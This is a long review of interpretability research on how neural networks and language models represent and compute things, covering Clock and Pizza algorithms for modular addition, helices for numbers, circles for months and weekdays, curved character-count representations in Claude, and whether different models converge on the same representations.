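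Zhong and colleagues suspect that some networks between the two extremes also mix algorithms, using some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. The gradual change in their measures suggests this, but they didn't isolate such a mixture. A network may therefore not use a single algorithm, even when every part of it is understandable.

### One algorithm after all?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already treated the Clock as one case of a general method for learning group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition and combining permutations. Other researchers then found a different kind of circuit in networks trained on permutations. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tried to unify the results at a higher level of abstraction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

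They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possible answers to a set called a coset, and only 10 belongs to both sets.

A neuron whose response follows a wave can pick out a set of evenly spaced numbers. In addition modulo 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds identically to numbers six apart, so it detects a remainder after division by 6. In addition modulo 67, a neuron of the same frequency has no exact set to detect because 67 is prime, but it still responds strongly to some numbers and not to others. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers it responds to strongly an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency roughly narrows down the answer, and the network combines the results.

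This leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it draws $m$ frequencies at random and adds up their cosines. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For an even chance of a 10% margin, four frequencies are enough when $n=59$ and eight when $n=5{,}900$. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in both kinds of transformer and in simpler feed-forward networks.

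One-layer networks without trainable embeddings learn about $n/2$ frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding embeddings or depth makes the number drop so much. The shared method also doesn't determine which frequencies a network will use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the choice depends on the network's random starting weights.

Under this abstraction, the Clock and the Pizza still differ in detail. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two implementations of one search algorithm, which can store their data differently and compile to quite different machine code. The abstraction keeps the claim that networks combine several rough clues about the answer but omits how they obtain each clue, which is what Zhong and colleagues had set out to distinguish. The two papers are largely compatible if Zhong and colleagues use "algorithm"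 to mean something more detailed than McCracken and colleagues do.

### Does the Clock exist?

A successor paper makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They grouped all the neurons that share a frequency and studied them together. In their model, before ReLU is applied, a first-layer neuron computes

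$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R).$$

If its two phases are equal, this becomes

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

Such a neuron can respond only to the sum of the two embeddings, as in the Pizza algorithm. Across a group of these neurons, the possible inputs then form a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which keeps $a$ and $b$ separate.

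The researchers downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' original networks, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons, and the points formed a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results with either kind of attention. A network that received the embeddings side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus.

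This is strong evidence that the first layers are more alike than the two names suggest. The accompanying theorem adds less evidence, because it assumes neurons of a form that contains no products of $a$ and $b$, which already rules out the Clock. The argument therefore depends on how well that assumption fits trained networks. In networks with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some neurons with an extra Clock-like term, and they describe attention as a weak way of combining the inputs.

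They also retested the two older measures. Neither always separated the two types of transformer, but the average gap in gradient symmetricity was large enough that they labelled it "very strong" in their table. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the types are very close on every measure.

If a network follows the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula can account for at most $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the variation in its output scores, because it lacks the factor that depends on $a-b$. For the constant-attention network, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% on each isolated circle and the Pizza formula for 99%. But Clock terms accounted for 95% in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, so its output can't have followed the Pizza formula alone, even if its first layer formed a disc. The evidence fits a range of mixtures better than it fits two separate algorithms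 or one algorithm shared by all the networks.

### Addition in language models

A network trained only on modular addition might use methods that a language model does not. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, add whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

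The researchers modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a linear transformation of

$$\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big)\quad\text{with } T=2,5,10,100,$$

using a sine and cosine for each of the four periods, nine numbers in all. A line combined with a circle traces a helix, so they call this a generalized helix. For 37, the circle of period 10 records that the last digit is 7, the circle of period 2 that the number is odd, and the circle of period 100 its approximate size.

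They tested the helix in GPT-J with activation patching, replacing the activation for a wrong first number with one for the right number and measuring how much the score for the right answer rose. At the best layer, the real activation raised the score by 8.34 and the fitted helix by 7.21. An approximation using the nine directions of greatest variation raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect.

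In GPT-J, attention moves the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position, mainly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but acknowledge that they couldn't isolate how the models make the helix for $a+b$ from the other two. A Clock and a Pizza differ at that step, so the experiments support circular inputs and a circular answer more strongly than they support the Clock. The researchers also say the Clock may be one of several methods working together, particularly in Llama.

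*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) studied the same three models but concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread across individual neurons. It classifies one neuron, for example, as responding to results between 4 and 6 and to a particular pattern of digits. On this view, the models arrive at correct answers by combining many such partial clues, without any overall procedure.

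The two descriptions overlap. A neuron that responds when an answer ends in 5 follows a wave of period 10, and one that responds to a range of answers can follow a wave with a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark used such waves to model the neurons that mattered most in GPT-J, and the fitted versions retained about 75% of the real neurons' performance. The remaining disagreement is over whether these neurons work together as a general rotation or each handle their own set of cases.

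Later evidence favours a general mechanism, though one that doesn't always use the geometry of the model's representations. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model computes $6+8=14$ using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, then converts 14 to February, rather than adding on the circle in which it represents months.

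*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a reusable circuit gives people reason to trust the model on sums it hasn't seen. The paper notes that this holds only if the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the answer. Finding the circuit in one kind of question doesn't show that either condition holds for another kind.

### Two ways to follow a shuffle

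In modular addition, both kinds of network can answer every possible question correctly. Which algorithm a network learns matters more when the algorithms fail on different inputs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found such a case. They trained models to follow three or five objects through a sequence of 100 shuffles and give their order after each one.

The obvious method, updating the order one shuffle at a time, would need a new layer for every step. Instead, the models appeared to combine neighbouring shuffles in groups. This works because shuffles are associative:

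$$a_0a_1a_2a_3=(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3).$$

One layer combines the shuffles in pairs, the next combines those results in pairs, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles because they can combine up to $2^7=128$. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

Other models used the parity-associative algorithm, which first works out the parity of the final order, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach. Parity rules out half the possible orders, leaving 60 of the 120 for five objects. The algorithm then uses a grouping procedure to find the right order among those.

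Several kinds of evidence separated the models into the same two types. In the parity type, a linear probe could read parity from early layers, and some attention heads focused on the shuffles that change it. In the other type, probes found parity only at the last layer or not at all. Copying activations from one sequence into another also produced the expected patterns. Li and colleagues point out that each algorithm would have to produce these patterns, but other mechanisms might too.

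Both types of model handled sequences of about the training length, but those with the purely associative algorithm generally did better on longer ones. Parity-type models often still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right. One could accurately describe the two methods as versions of a single abstract grouping algorithm, much as McCracken and colleagues did for modular addition, but that description would leave out the difference that predicts when the models fail.

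The researchers also investigated what determines which method a model learns. Changing only the order of the training data could change the method. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two methods, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text and the parity version if they hadn't.

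Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned. New models first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative algorithm. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity version, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Training first on random sequences made no difference.

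### What would settle it

Researchers could take networks trained on modular addition with ordinary attention and fix their attention weights at the average values. A Clock that multiplies through attention should then fail, while a Pizza should lose little accuracy. They could also keep only one circular embedding at a time in the same networks to see whether the errors depend on the difference between the inputs. Running both tests on hundreds of networks, including those without circular embeddings, would show how common each method and each mixture of methods is.

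An experiment on addition in language models could rotate every circle in a number's helix by the amount corresponding to adding one, and shift the helix's linear part to match. If the model has a general rotation mechanism, the answer should rise by one about equally reliably for all pairs of numbers. If it relies on separate heuristics, the change should work for some pairs and fail for others, in a pattern researchers could predict from the neurons involved. Researchers would still have to find the multiplication in layers 14 to 18 to identify the rotation as a Clock.

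Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the two shuffle-tracking methods on ordinary language. Stories in which people repeatedly swap objects would test this. As the stories get longer, a model that uses the parity method should lose track of who has which object but still get the parity of the arrangement right.

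## Are concepts single directions, and where does their geometry come from?

Networks that learn modular addition often place the numbers on a circle, and GPT-J places them on a helix. Both shapes need more than one dimension, which conflicts with a common assumption in interpretability research that each concept in a language model has its own single direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

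The assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, a study from Tegmark's group, break the hypothesis into three parts. A network represents each feature $i$ as a one-dimensional direction $d_i$, it combines features by adding them, and only a few features are active at once. An activation is then

$$x=\sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i=0 .$$

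Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, accept the adding and the sparsity but doubt that every feature is one-dimensional. Their version, also from Tegmark's group, replaces the number $f_i$ with a short list of numbers $\mathbf{f}_i$ and the direction $d_i$ with a matrix $V_i$:

$$x=\sum_i V_i\,\mathbf{f}_i .$$

A circle of weekdays can be one term in this sum. It is still linear in that it lies in a plane and adds to the rest of the activation, but no single direction in that plane can represent all seven days in their circular order.

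### What counts as a multi-dimensional feature

Any two one-dimensional features plotted together make a two-dimensional cloud of points, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition of multidimensional features that excludes such pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds, each with its own axis, would be parts that are never active together.

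Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature comes to each. To measure independence, they try every rotation and record the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates, which is how much one coordinate reveals about the other. For the other condition, they find the narrow band that contains the largest share of the points.

Seven weekdays spaced evenly on a circle are irreducible by both measures. If one coordinate of a day is $-0.22$, the other must be close to $+0.97$ or $-0.97$, so the coordinates are far from independent. A straight line can pass through at most two of the seven days. By contrast, if seven dog breeds each have a separate axis, six of the seven are at zero on any given axis.

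### Searching for circles

Engels and colleagues argue that the directions a sparse autoencoder learns contain traces of circles, even though it is designed to find single directions. It could reconstruct every point on a circle from a few directions, but it would often need two at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It is therefore likely to learn many directions around the circle, each close to its neighbours.

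The researchers therefore grouped an autoencoder's directions by similarity. For each group, they rebuilt the activations using only the directions in that group, then looked at the shape the resulting points formed. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each set arranged in order around its own circle. In Mistral 7B, a newer open model, they found circles for days and months.

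The researchers first spotted the GPT-2 circles by eye, then scored all 1,000 groups for irreducibility. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, which is good evidence that the scores detect real structure. The study shows that some features aren't single directions, but the researchers found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the method misses them.

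### Do models use the circles?

To find out, Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. Neither model could do the same sums when the researchers wrote them as modular arithmetic. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, so having a neat representation doesn't guarantee that a model can compute with it.

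For the two larger models, the researchers trained a probe to map the activation for each day to its place on a circle. They then moved the activation to the place for another day, which they calculated as

$$\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\big)$$

for day number $\alpha$. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions, so only the point on the circle still identified the day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

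The plane the autoencoder found worked nearly as well as one fitted to the questions, and it worked better in other layers. Both planes came from layer 8 of Mistral. Intervening there with the fitted plane lowered the original answer's score to an average of 2.58 below the new answer's, compared with 2.01 below for the autoencoder's plane. When the researchers used the same planes two layers earlier, the fitted one had almost no effect, while the autoencoder's still produced a gap of 2.32.

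These experiments show that the models read the day or month from a circle, but not that they add on that circle. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers. Both findings can be true if the circle represents the input and a separate circuit does the addition.

### Counting characters in Claude

The most detailed evidence about curved representations comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied how the model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to count characters, work out the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

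When the researchers averaged the activations for each count of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. Ten autoencoder-style features covered the curve, each responding to a range of counts. A linear probe after the second layer also predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which would usually suggest that the count is a single direction.

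Removing the six-dimensional subspace mainly damaged predictions where the next token was a line break. In a finer test on one prompt, the researchers replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve also has a purpose. To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the current count $i$ with the line width $k$. An attention head compares two vectors by taking their dot product. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only compute something like $i\times k$, which keeps growing and has no peak at the right place. On a circle, the head can rotate one of the vectors by a fixed angle first, and the dot product becomes

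$$\cos\big(\theta(k-i-\varepsilon)\big),$$

which peaks when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this on the model's more complicated curve. Several heads use different values of $\varepsilon$, and together they give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

Extra dimensions also help the model keep neighbouring counts apart. Placing 150 well-separated points on a straight line would require some very long vectors, which transformers handle badly. A curve can separate the points while keeping their vectors similar in length.

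Curvature causes problems for steering, which usually pushes an activation in a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model inferred the mean and spread of the numbers, and its activations for different means formed an arc. The researchers tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 by pushing the activation for 300 halfway towards the one for 700. The straight path cut across the arc, and the model's predictions became much too spread out. Following the arc kept the spread closer to the correct value.

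Sarfati and colleagues also found that a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from 350 became less accurate the further along the arc they applied it, so a direction can be accurate locally without being accurate across the whole range.

### Truth and the word "not"

Truth seemed a good candidate for a single direction because Marks and Tegmark used one to change whether a model judged statements true or false. The main difficulty is negation, on which some earlier truth probes had already failed.

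Later researchers proposed a second dimension to account for such failures. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for a plain statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activation, measured from its average, is then

$$x=\tau\,t_1+\tau p\,t_2 .$$

The direction $t_1$ always tracks truth, while $t_2$ reverses when the statement contains "not".

Suppose $t_2$ is twice as strong as $t_1$, so "Paris is in France" is at $(1,2)$ and "Paris is in Japan" is at $(-1,-2)$. A probe trained on plain statements like these learns the direction $(1,2)$. "Paris is not in Japan" is at $(1,-2)$, where the probe's score is $1-4=-3$, so the probe classifies this true statement as false. It misclassifies every negated statement, even though it classifies every plain one correctly. If the training set contains equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the difference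 between the average true and false activations is $(2,0)$, and a probe using that direction classifies all of them correctly. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that training on statements together with their opposites usually helped.

A second dimension would mean that a direction learned from plain statements isn't *the* truth direction. It would be a smaller problem for the linear representation hypothesis. If half the statements are negated, the two coordinates are statistically independent, so Engels and colleagues' definition would count them as two one-dimensional features. Truth would then need two directions, but they wouldn't form a single two-dimensional feature like the circle of weekdays.

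### Facts that a linear map can and can't recover

Much of what a language model knows links one thing to another, such as Miles Davis to the trumpet. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model retrieves such facts in a linear way. The team came from MIT, including Andreas, and from Northeastern, Harvard and the Technion. For each relation, such as "plays the instrument", they looked for one matrix $W$ and one vector $b$ that would turn the activation $s$ for any subject into the model's final activation $o$ for the answer:

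$$o\approx \beta W s+b .$$

For each of eight examples, they calculated how the model's final activation would respond to tiny changes in the subject's activation. $W$ is the average of those responses, so this map wasn't trained on the correct answers as a probe would be. The constant $\beta$ corrects for $W$'s tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

The researchers tested 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, using only facts the model already got right. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. It did better than adding a fixed vector to the subject, and better than a regression trained on the same number of examples. But for the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. Failures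 were most common when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

They also used the inverse of $W$ to calculate how the activation for Miles Davis should change to make the model output "guitar" as his instrument. For the relations where the map worked well, this kind of edit was about as effective as inserting the activation of a real guitarist. For almost all relations, editing succeeded more often than prediction, so a rough linear map can be good enough to change an answer without fully describing how the model computes it.

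The maps can also recover facts when the model's output is wrong. When a prompt twice stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J nearly always repeated it. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was correct 2% of the time, while the relation's linear map, applied to the subject's activation, ranked the correct answer first 54% of the time.

"Linear" has a broader meaning here than in the claim about single directions. If months lie on a circle, rotating it by 30 degrees takes each month to the next. That rotation is a linear map, but adding a fixed vector to every month would not have the same effect. A model can therefore use linear operations on features that aren't single directions. The result for chief executives is a more serious challenge, because no linear map seems to work.

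### Crystals, lobes and a cucumber

If many features are directions, those directions may form a pattern. Li and colleagues looked for patterns at three scales among the sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google.

At the smallest scale they looked for "crystals", which are parallelograms formed by concepts such as man, woman, king and queen. If one vector represents the change from male to female, then woman minus man should equal queen minus king. Their first search of the autoencoder's features found mostly noise. They then turned to the model's own activations for pairs of words that other researchers had matched, such as countries and capitals. These weren't good parallelograms either, partly because the activations also encode word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern".

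To remove such distractions, Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. The parallelograms then looked far better. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, the method might also find directions that make arbitrary groups of word pairs look tight and distinct, and the researchers don't report running it on shuffled pairs. The improvement is also in the model's activations, not in autoencoder features, so it only weakly supports their broader claim about crystals among those features.

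The evidence is much better at the middle scale. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens. For each pair of features they calculated

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}},$$

where $a$ is the number of blocks in which both were active, $d$ the number in which neither was, and $b$ and $c$ the numbers in which only the first or only the second was. If both features are active in 20 blocks out of 100, neither in 70, and each alone in 5, then $\phi$ is 0.73.

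The researchers grouped features by this measure, without using their directions, and called the groups "lobes". When there were two lobes, one specialized in code and mathematics and the other in ordinary English. The features in a lobe also tended to point in similar directions. The lobes' agreement with groups based on direction was 954 standard deviations higher than when the researchers shuffled those groups' labels. A classifier also predicted the lobes from the features' directions 74 standard deviations better than it did from random directions.

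These very large figures show that the relationship isn't chance, but they don't measure how strong it is. Some relationship was also to be expected, because autoencoders often split one concept into several similar features, which would point in nearly the same direction and appear in the same documents. A stricter test would merge these near-duplicates before looking for lobes.

At the largest scale, the researchers compared the whole cloud of features with a round Gaussian cloud. The feature cloud was longer in some directions than others, and its widths shrank according to a power law, so they described it as a "fractal cucumber". Almost no real data is perfectly round, so this comparison rules out very little. The differences between layers are more informative. The widths shrank fastest in the middle layers, with an exponent of $-0.47$ at layer 12 and about $-0.25$ at layers 0 and 24.

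Li and colleagues also tested for clusters using a fairer comparison, a Gaussian cloud with the same widths as the real one. They conclude that clustering is strongest in the middle layers, but they report lower values there on a measure they define so that higher values mean more clustering. I don't think this result can support their conclusion until they resolve the contradiction.

### Patterns that random data share

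Comparison with random data has weakened a related claim from outside MIT. Park and colleagues reported that language models represent hierarchically related concepts, such as animal and mammal, at right angles, and categories as polytopes (solids with flat faces, such as tetrahedra). *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) reports that Golechha and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in random sets of unrelated concepts too.

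Near-right angles and tetrahedra are unsurprising in high-dimensional space. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 2,048 dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the directions are usually within two or three degrees of a right angle. Any four points representing words form the corners of a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, whatever the words mean.

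The same problem affects a prediction in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which derives near-right angles between unrelated concepts from assumptions about how text arises. Random vectors also meet at near-right angles, so finding them in models is poor evidence for the theory, though it may well be the correct explanation. The ordered circles of days and months are harder to explain by chance, since seven random points would almost never fall in calendar order.

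### Why months form a circle

Li and colleagues say they haven't explained why their patterns form. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), who are not from MIT, offer a good explanation for calendars, timelines and maps. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, they trace these shapes to how often words appear near each other. They began with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from these co-occurrences and produce static word vectors of the kind Barenholtz probed.

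Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. Such a model effectively works from a table

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

which is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that the coordinates of the learned vectors are the main eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

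The key assumption is that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Under this symmetry, March and April appear together as often as August and September. Karkada and colleagues found that text follows this rule quite closely.

An example with four seasons shows how a circle follows. Suppose the entry in the table is 4 for a season with itself, 2 for neighbouring seasons and 1 for opposite ones:

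$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&2&1&2\\2&4&2&1\\1&2&4&2\\2&1&2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

One eigenvector gives every season the same value, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The next two are $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$, both with an eigenvalue of 3. Using them as coordinates puts winter at $(1,0)$, spring at $(0,1)$, summer at $(-1,0)$ and autumn at $(0,-1)$, up to a common scale. The seasons lie in order around a circle, although the table doesn't explicitly describe one. The last eigenvector, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, has an eigenvalue of only 1 and adds a small variation that alternates from one season to the next.

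The same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle. Their coordinates are sine and cosine waves:

$$w_i\propto\big(a_1\cos k_1x_i,\ a_1\sin k_1x_i,\ a_2\cos k_2x_i,\ a_2\sin k_2x_i,\dots\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a word's position in the cycle. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by $\sigma$, the waves have strengths

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}} .$$

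Slow waves are therefore stronger than fast ones. The slowest pair makes the circle, and the faster ones make ripples. Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them, similar to the one for character counts in Claude. These shapes matched both the word embeddings that the researchers trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from a table for 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a common verb.) Thousands of other words share the seasonal pattern, so deleting 144 entries barely affects it. For example, "ski" appears more often with December, and "beach" with August. Adding a few strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months,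 while number words such as "seven" didn't help.

The theory covers word embeddings and doesn't yet explain the match with language models, which is an empirical finding. Language models also use context. When a sentence made it clear that "May" was a month, the representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer. The theory doesn't cover hierarchies of concepts either, though *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the same kind of explanation to them.

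### What this means for the maps of space and time

Karkada and colleagues also offer an explanation for Gurnee and Tegmark's maps. If nearby places appear together more often in text, the strongest coordinates of their vectors should vary slowly across the map. They calculated these patterns for the 48 contiguous US states using only the distances between the states' centres. Word embeddings and language models showed similar patterns.

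A linear probe can turn such waves into a coordinate even if the model has no axis for latitude or for the year. For a position $x$ between $-1$ and $1$,

$$x=\frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sin\pi x-\tfrac12\sin2\pi x+\tfrac13\sin3\pi x-\cdots\Big).$$

Each sine is one of the vector's coordinates, so the probe only needs the right weights. In this idealized case, the first three terms give an $R^2$ of 0.83. A linear probe can therefore score well on a curved representation, as one did on Claude's character counts. According to the theory, halving the probe's squared error takes about twice as many coordinates for a timeline and about four times as many for a map.

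Modell's reanalysis of Llama-2-7B partly fits this account. The time feature that the activations encoded most accurately was almost exactly the year, followed by features that rose and fell over the decades. For US places, three slowly varying features stood out. But the theory doesn't explain his state-sized features, or why Llama-2's advantage in Barenholtz's tests came mostly from getting the country right. Borders break the symmetry the theory assumes, because two towns in the same country probably appear together more often than two equally distant towns on either side of a border. Karkada and colleagues tested whole states, so their map couldn't show this effect.

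The statistical explanation makes the maps less surprising as a discovery about language models, since much simpler systems should form them too. But a language model can still use them. Modell changed Llama-2's answers about release dates by moving activations along the curve for time, and the weekday experiments did the same with a circle. Interventions like these are needed to show that a model relies on such a shape, because co-occurrence can explain only why the shape is there.

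## Do different models arrive at the same representation?

If the statistics of text arrange the months in a circle, models trained separately on similar text should all learn that circle. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), by Phillip Isola and three MIT colleagues, makes the much broader claim that neural networks are converging on one representation, even when some learn from text and others from photographs. Its argument is that a photograph and its caption record the same world, so a model that gets good enough at handling either should end up representing that world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Akarsh Kumar, also at MIT, and three researchers elsewhere reply that a network can perform perfectly while its representation is disorganized.

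### Comparing models by their neighbours

Nobody can compare two models' activations number by number, because the numbers mean different things in each model. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items are close together in each. They run $n$ photographs through a vision model and the matching captions through a language model. For item $i$, let $S_{\text{img}}(i)$ be the $k$ items whose photographs have the closest activations, and $S_{\text{text}}(i)$ the $k$ items whose captions do. The alignment score is the average overlap:

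$$m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_{\text{img}}(i)\cap S_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose there are five items, a kitten, a puppy, a wolf, a taxi and a bus, and $k=2$. The kitten's nearest photographs are the puppy and the wolf. Its nearest captions are the puppy and the taxi, perhaps because the kitten and the taxi are both on a street. The two sets share one of two items, so the kitten scores 0.5. If the other four items score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the alignment is 0.5. This is no better than chance, because two random picks from the other four items would also overlap by half on average. In general, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$.

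The actual experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and $k=10$, so the score expected by chance was about 0.01. Huh and colleagues computed the score for every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other and kept the highest. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks aligned more closely with one another.

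The highest score between vision and language was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences. They report only a very weak trend on a stricter measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of items, including very dissimilar ones such as an orange and Bill Gates, and they argue that exactly how dissimilar such items are may not matter.

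### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why different models might arrive at the same representation. First, every extra task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a model that has to do many tasks. Second, a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. However, it can also fit the same data in more ways, which by itself would make models less alike. The third reason addresses this problem. Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size.

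They also work out what the shared endpoint could be. Some models learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. In an ideal case, training gives such a model vectors $f$ with

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}+\text{constant},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur near each other. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the first term is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A model that sees photographs of the events and one that reads about them both get this number, provided each event has exactly one photograph and one description. This is close to the statistical explanation for the circle of months, extended beyond text. As an example, the researchers recovered similar arrangements of colours from co-occurrence in images and in language, and both resembled human perception.

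Photographs and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a sentence that is hard to photograph. They suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share limits how closely their representations can align. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did raise alignment scores.

### A shared space inside one model

Yoon Kim's work at MIT examines how a single model represents several kinds of data. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that the model uses a shared space in its middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together whatever form they take.

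They first compared activations for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. Translated pairs had more similar activations than mismatched pairs, most clearly in the middle layers. They then used the "logit lens", which converts an intermediate activation into next-token scores. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word from about layer 17 until layer 31. In Baichuan-2, whose training data was mostly Chinese, the pattern reversed, and the intermediate activations for English text were closer to Chinese words.

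Wu and colleagues found the same kind of effect well beyond translation. The activation for "5+3" resembled the one for "two plus six" more than those for sums with different values. After a comma in a Python list, the logit lens gave "and" a higher score than "or" or "not", although "and" would be wrong there in Python. The evidence from plain coloured images is weaker. The word nearest to an image patch named the right colour at most a little over 20% of the time, though it was picked from the model's whole vocabulary.

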